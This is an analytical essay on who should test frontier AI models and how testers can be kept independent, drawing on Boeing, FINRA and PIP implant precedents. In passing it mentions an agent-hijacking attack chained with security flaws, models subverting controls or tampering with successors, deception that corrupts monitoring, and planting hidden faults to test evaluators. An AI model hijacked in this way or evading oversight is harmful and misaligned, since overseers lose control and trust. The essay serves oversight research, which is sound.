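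If the whole procedure were secret, the public would have to take too much on trust. A developer that fails needs to know whether the testers used the right model version and counted attempts fairly, and it can check both without seeing the answers to next month's tasks. Europe's road test suggests a sensible compromise, in which the rules are public but the exact traffic and speeds on the day aren't known in advance.

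Under an AI standard, testers could publish the scoring rules, the containment requirements, a few sample tasks and the methods for writing new ones, while keeping the current questions secret. A small group of independent experts could check the full set for errors. After retiring a set, testers could publish any tasks that wouldn't help an attacker, so that others could look for mistakes and recalculate old scores.

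Before the test, testers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret questions, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered a question. Once the questions became public, anyone could confirm that the testers hadn't changed them after seeing the results. The fingerprint couldn't show that the questions were good, and for tasks too dangerous to publish, the public would still depend on the experts allowed to read them.

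## Who should run the tests, and who checks the testers?

Whoever employs the experts who read a secret test may prefer some results to others. A developer can test its own model or leave the work to an industry-funded body, a private evaluator or a government agency, but each of the four lacks something that good testing requires.

### What each tester can count on

A developer has every version of its model, the training records, the staff who built it and more computing power than any outsider, but it also earns money from releasing the model.

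An industry body could hire good engineers with its members' fees, but unless a law required disclosure, it would see only what members agreed to show it. Its members are rivals, so each has a reason to want strict tests for the others, but they also share an interest in tests that all of them can pass.

Private evaluators depend on contracts, and developers set most of the terms. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

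The developer can also influence what an evaluator publishes. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. After an earlier review of OpenAI's methods, METR (2025) reported that the company's checks had not changed METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had asked METR to remove a comparison with a confidential draft. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI followed up on METR's advice about thresholds.

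According to an index by the Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators who independently test an OpenAI model already on the market may publish their findings without the company's approval. They therefore have the most freedom to publish when their findings can no longer delay the model's launch.

Testers can have ties to AI companies even when the companies don't pay them. METR said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It acknowledged that this free use, and its work with unreleased models, give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work there. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, thinks such ties are hard to avoid because the experts' careers will have crossed.

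Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, and they can be very skilled. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. But government testers need developers' consent for early access in the United States and Britain, and they answer to politicians who may want to help or punish a company.

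| | Access | Expertise | Money | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, from the start of training | Knows its own models best | The largest computing budget | None, since it profits from release |
| Industry body | What members agree to give | Can recruit from members | Members' fees | Depends on its board and on any government supervisor |
| Private evaluator | Set by contract, sometimes only a few days | Specialised, but only a few dozen organisations exist | Grants or fees, often with free computing | Needs the developer's goodwill for future access |
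| Government agency | By agreement, unless a law compels it | Can add classified knowledge | Public budget | Free of the developer, exposed to politics |

Older industries have tried versions of the first three arrangements, with a government agency or public authority supervising each one. The failures of these arrangements came mostly from the terms on which the testers worked.

### Boeing's staff as the government's inspectors

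The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new aircraft design meets its safety rules before airlines can use it to carry passengers. The agency has too few engineers to check every calculation, and federal law lets it authorise people outside the agency to make some of these findings.

The FAA once appointed individual Boeing engineers to review evidence and sign findings on its behalf, and they dealt with the agency directly. Under a later programme, Organization Designation Authorization, it authorises the company instead. Boeing chose, paid and managed the engineers who did this work. For each project, the FAA and Boeing agreed on a plan that listed the required findings. The FAA kept some and delegated the rest to Boeing's unit, and it could delegate more as the project went on. The unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

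Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. False readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

A 2019 review by US and foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA hadn't properly understood MCAS. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the information about it was scattered among documents that different people read. The FAA therefore couldn't judge whether the work it had delegated was adequate.

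The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published a harsher report in 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he considered the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about this, but Boeing never told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

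A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary also examined the delegation system, judged it effective overall and advised the FAA to improve it. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in who joins a company's unit, protected the members' right to talk to the agency directly and prohibited interference with their work. The FAA must also examine the assumptions behind certain critical design features before it delegates the findings on them.

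Boeing had the knowledge that defenders of self-testing cite. The inquiries suggest that its engineers also needed to be able to speak directly to someone outside the company, and that the FAA needed enough expertise to know which findings were too important to delegate.

### FINRA

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed standards body, is a private nonprofit that regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. These firms provide most of its money through fees based on their income, staff and trading. FINRA also collects fines, but its policy is to ignore them when setting employees' pay, so that staff don't gain from punishing more firms.

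FINRA's power comes from the law, which generally requires brokers that deal with the public to be members, so expulsion can end a broker's business. FINRA can also inspect, fine or suspend firms, demand their records, and bar individuals from the industry, but it can't send anyone to prison.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment, and most need its approval. It can also change the rules itself and inspect FINRA's work. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board has more people from outside the industry than from member firms.

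Critics think that FINRA will be too gentle with brokers because they fund it. They cite Allen Stanford, who sold false certificates of deposit in a fraud of about $7 billion. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA and its predecessor had received credible warnings from several sources. Staff had doubted whether they had authority over the certificates and dropped the matter. A similar body for AI could make the same mistake if it had authority only over products on sale and the danger came from a model that a company used only internally.

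Others object that FINRA uses government power without the usual limits on government, such as freedom of information law. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine was likely to win its argument that a private body can't make the final decision on such a penalty.

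A standards body for AI that started without government oversight would be funded like FINRA but would lack its authority. Developers could leave without losing their customers, and nobody could overrule the body if it favoured its founders.

### The PIP breast implants

Private companies called notified bodies check riskier medical devices before manufacturers can sell them in the EU. A national authority approves each notified body, but the manufacturer chooses which one to hire and pays its fees.

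The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German testing firm TÜV Rheinland. The firm approved PIP's design and its quality system, which specified medical-grade silicone. For years, PIP then filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors. About 300,000 or more women received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland never looked at the company's business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records could have shown that PIP bought far too little medical-grade silicone for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

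The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law then in force didn't generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, examine records or test devices. They had to act only if there were signs that a device might not comply. Later that year the EU adopted the stricter Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A lead auditor can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. National authorities and European Commission experts jointly examine the notified bodies themselves.

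Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. The stricter rules caused delays because there were too few notified bodies to process every device. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older products to 2027 or 2028. AI has even fewer qualified evaluators, so a government that suddenly required deep audits might have to choose between long delays and superficial work.

An AI developer could deceive testers as PIP did, by giving them one version of a model and selling another. A tester who saw only the version it received would not detect the switch.

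### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for how much an audit can prove. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how long the auditors stay, what they see and how much they must trust the company. The costs in the table are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | A claim it could support | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with its filters on or off, and some internal information | Testers found no evidence in three weeks that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take great effort to draw out, and anything the company conceals | $300,000–600,000 |
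| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, plus training logs, decision records and staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and the authority to examine any process or decision | No training run above an agreed size went undisclosed | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
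| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspections of buildings and hardware, with tamper-evident records | The company kept to agreed restrictions even if it tried to cheat | Completely new ways to evade inspection | Several million dollars a year |

TÜV Rheinland's work for PIP was closest to the lowest level, because it relied mainly on what the company chose to present. At AAL-2, auditors would develop a statistical signature of the model they tested and use it to check that customers were getting the same model, which is like testing the silicone in a finished implant.

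The proposal, published in January 2026, recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not feasible at the time of publication, but possibly feasible in 2027 with heavy investment. Cost would be a minor obstacle for big companies. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, the cut-off in Anthropic's policy proposal, a $1 million audit would take up 0.1% of that budget.

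The paper also sets independence rules that tighten with each level. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company, and a cooling-off period should apply when people move between the auditor and the company. From AAL-3, someone other than the company must fund the audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what they couldn't see, as financial auditors may do.

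An auditor paid by the developer it audits may be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract, even if the fee is the same for every result. Instead, all developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Developers then couldn't choose a lenient auditor or drop a strict one.

Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if governments followed the paper's advice. Its description of the limits of testing is still useful, because it gives readers grounds to distrust an evaluator that claims too much from a short test.

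### Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators

Evaluators have long asked to work inside the companies, with access to more than the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do damage while a company uses it internally, for instance by tampering with its successor.

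In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that these teams could check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic pledged to do this, and Altman then made the same promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reports that Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access, but that the firm also has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. The companies didn't address this possible conflict in their press releases. Accounting rules restrict such combinations of roles, because a firm that earns money from a client's sales has a reason to avoid publishing bad news about the product.

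OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover four organisations, each with different tasks and terms.

| Assessor | Task | Who chooses the questions | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people study for four months whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors | Apollo tests four claims within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information |
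| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR, within that run and the agreed access | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | Transluce, within a selection that OpenAI approves | A report on released models only, with possible redactions |
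| Goodfire | Examines the inner workings of models during training | The work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of payment. Transluce takes no fee, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, including the parts the public can't read.

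Goodfire's position is less clear. thezvi thinks its role looks like contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it wants to remain separate. But a company isn't the obvious choice to judge a developer that would like to buy it.

Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, include some useful rules on publication. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not what it was.

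The main dispute is over contact with employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance the people Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

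A Boeing engineer worried about MCAS would have faced a similar obstacle if he had needed the company's permission to call the FAA. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety employees, reportedly over information they shared in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

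Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. That claim needs confirmation, but it would fit Apollo's description of the work as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation.

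Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, rejecting the word "independent" because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has a conflict of interest too. The article's criticism seems right about the company as a whole but too strong about the individual studies. METR can choose its own experiments within one training run and could find serious faults. That would support a claim about that run, but a clean result would provide little evidence about OpenAI's other models or how its managers make decisions.

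Apollo's pilot comes close to AAL-2 in length and depth but falls short on breadth, since an audit at that level would include interviews with staff from safety, security, policy and product teams.

### Laws and bills on auditors

Voluntary agreements leave the developer free to choose its evaluator, narrow the work or end it. Lawmakers have proposed several ways to change this.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would license private organisations to certify AI models. Under the original bill, an organisation would send the state attorney general a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. If the attorney general approved the plan, the organisation could certify models for a renewable three-year period, and it would have to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements. The attorney general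 could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or used outdated methods.

Developers would volunteer for certification because they could use the certificate as a defence in court if a certified model injured someone or damaged property. This is a strong incentive, but as with the notified bodies, developers would prefer whichever licensed organisation was easiest to satisfy. An injured person could then lose a case because that organisation had done poor work. The attorney general's office would need its own AI experts to notice such failures.

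AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in the same session, would register auditors instead. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any AI audit required by state law. The agency would publish the auditors' details and give people a way to report misconduct. A register can expose an auditor with a bad record, but enrolment alone doesn't prove that an auditor can test a frontier model. The bill also wouldn't itself require any developer to hire an auditor.

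States can also try to require outside audits, which is the subject of Illinois' SB 315. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. OpenAI supports it. The value of such a requirement depends on how the law defines access. If "embedded" can mean six weeks with approved documents and colleagues, OpenAI's pilots may already come close to meeting the requirement.

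Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own. Someone with the power to order a fix also has to learn about a failed test. FINRA can expel a broker and the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, but neither AB 1405 nor a voluntary pilot gives AI evaluators an authority with such power to report to.

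### Would developers be grading their own work?

Critics of letting developers test their own models compare it to letting students mark their own exams. Developers can answer that nobody else has the knowledge of the models or the computers needed to test them properly.

This answer has some merit. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with features that OpenAI had designed, so an outsider testing it without them would have underestimated it. Outsiders can also have more material than they can analyse themselves. Mother Jones reports that the team that investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

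But developers can share both advantages. OpenAI is already paying for Transluce's computing, and Anthropic has promised staff and computing power to government testers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access takes up a developer's staff time and could leak its secrets, especially if the same evaluator works for its rivals. They think companies can manage this with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every file an outsider opens, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away.

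Developers' knowledge and computers are therefore a good reason to have them run many of the tests, but not to let them choose which results outsiders check. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results, ten of them are wrong, and an auditor can detect a wrong result by repeating the test. If the auditor repeats 20 tests chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong result is about 66%, and with 50 tests it rises to about 95%. If the developer chooses the tests, the auditor could repeat 190 and find no wrong results. An auditor could check a large testing programme at a quarter of its cost, as long as the tests were chosen at random and the developer couldn't predict which ones.

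Sampling checks only the tests that the developer chose to run. PIP's documents were in order, but the problem was in something its auditors didn't examine. So an outside evaluator also needs time to investigate its own questions, and the developer's employees need a way to suggest questions to it in private.

Evaluators also need supervision. OpenAI reported that Irregular, one of its outside testers, misconfigured a hacking test and let models reach the internet. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects US accounting firms. The nonprofit could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

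Such a body could test evaluators directly by secretly training an open model to misbehave in a particular situation, then asking each evaluator to examine it under the usual testing conditions. An evaluator that missed the planted fault would have to explain why. If most evaluators missed it in five days but found it when given 20, developers would struggle to justify allowing only five days.
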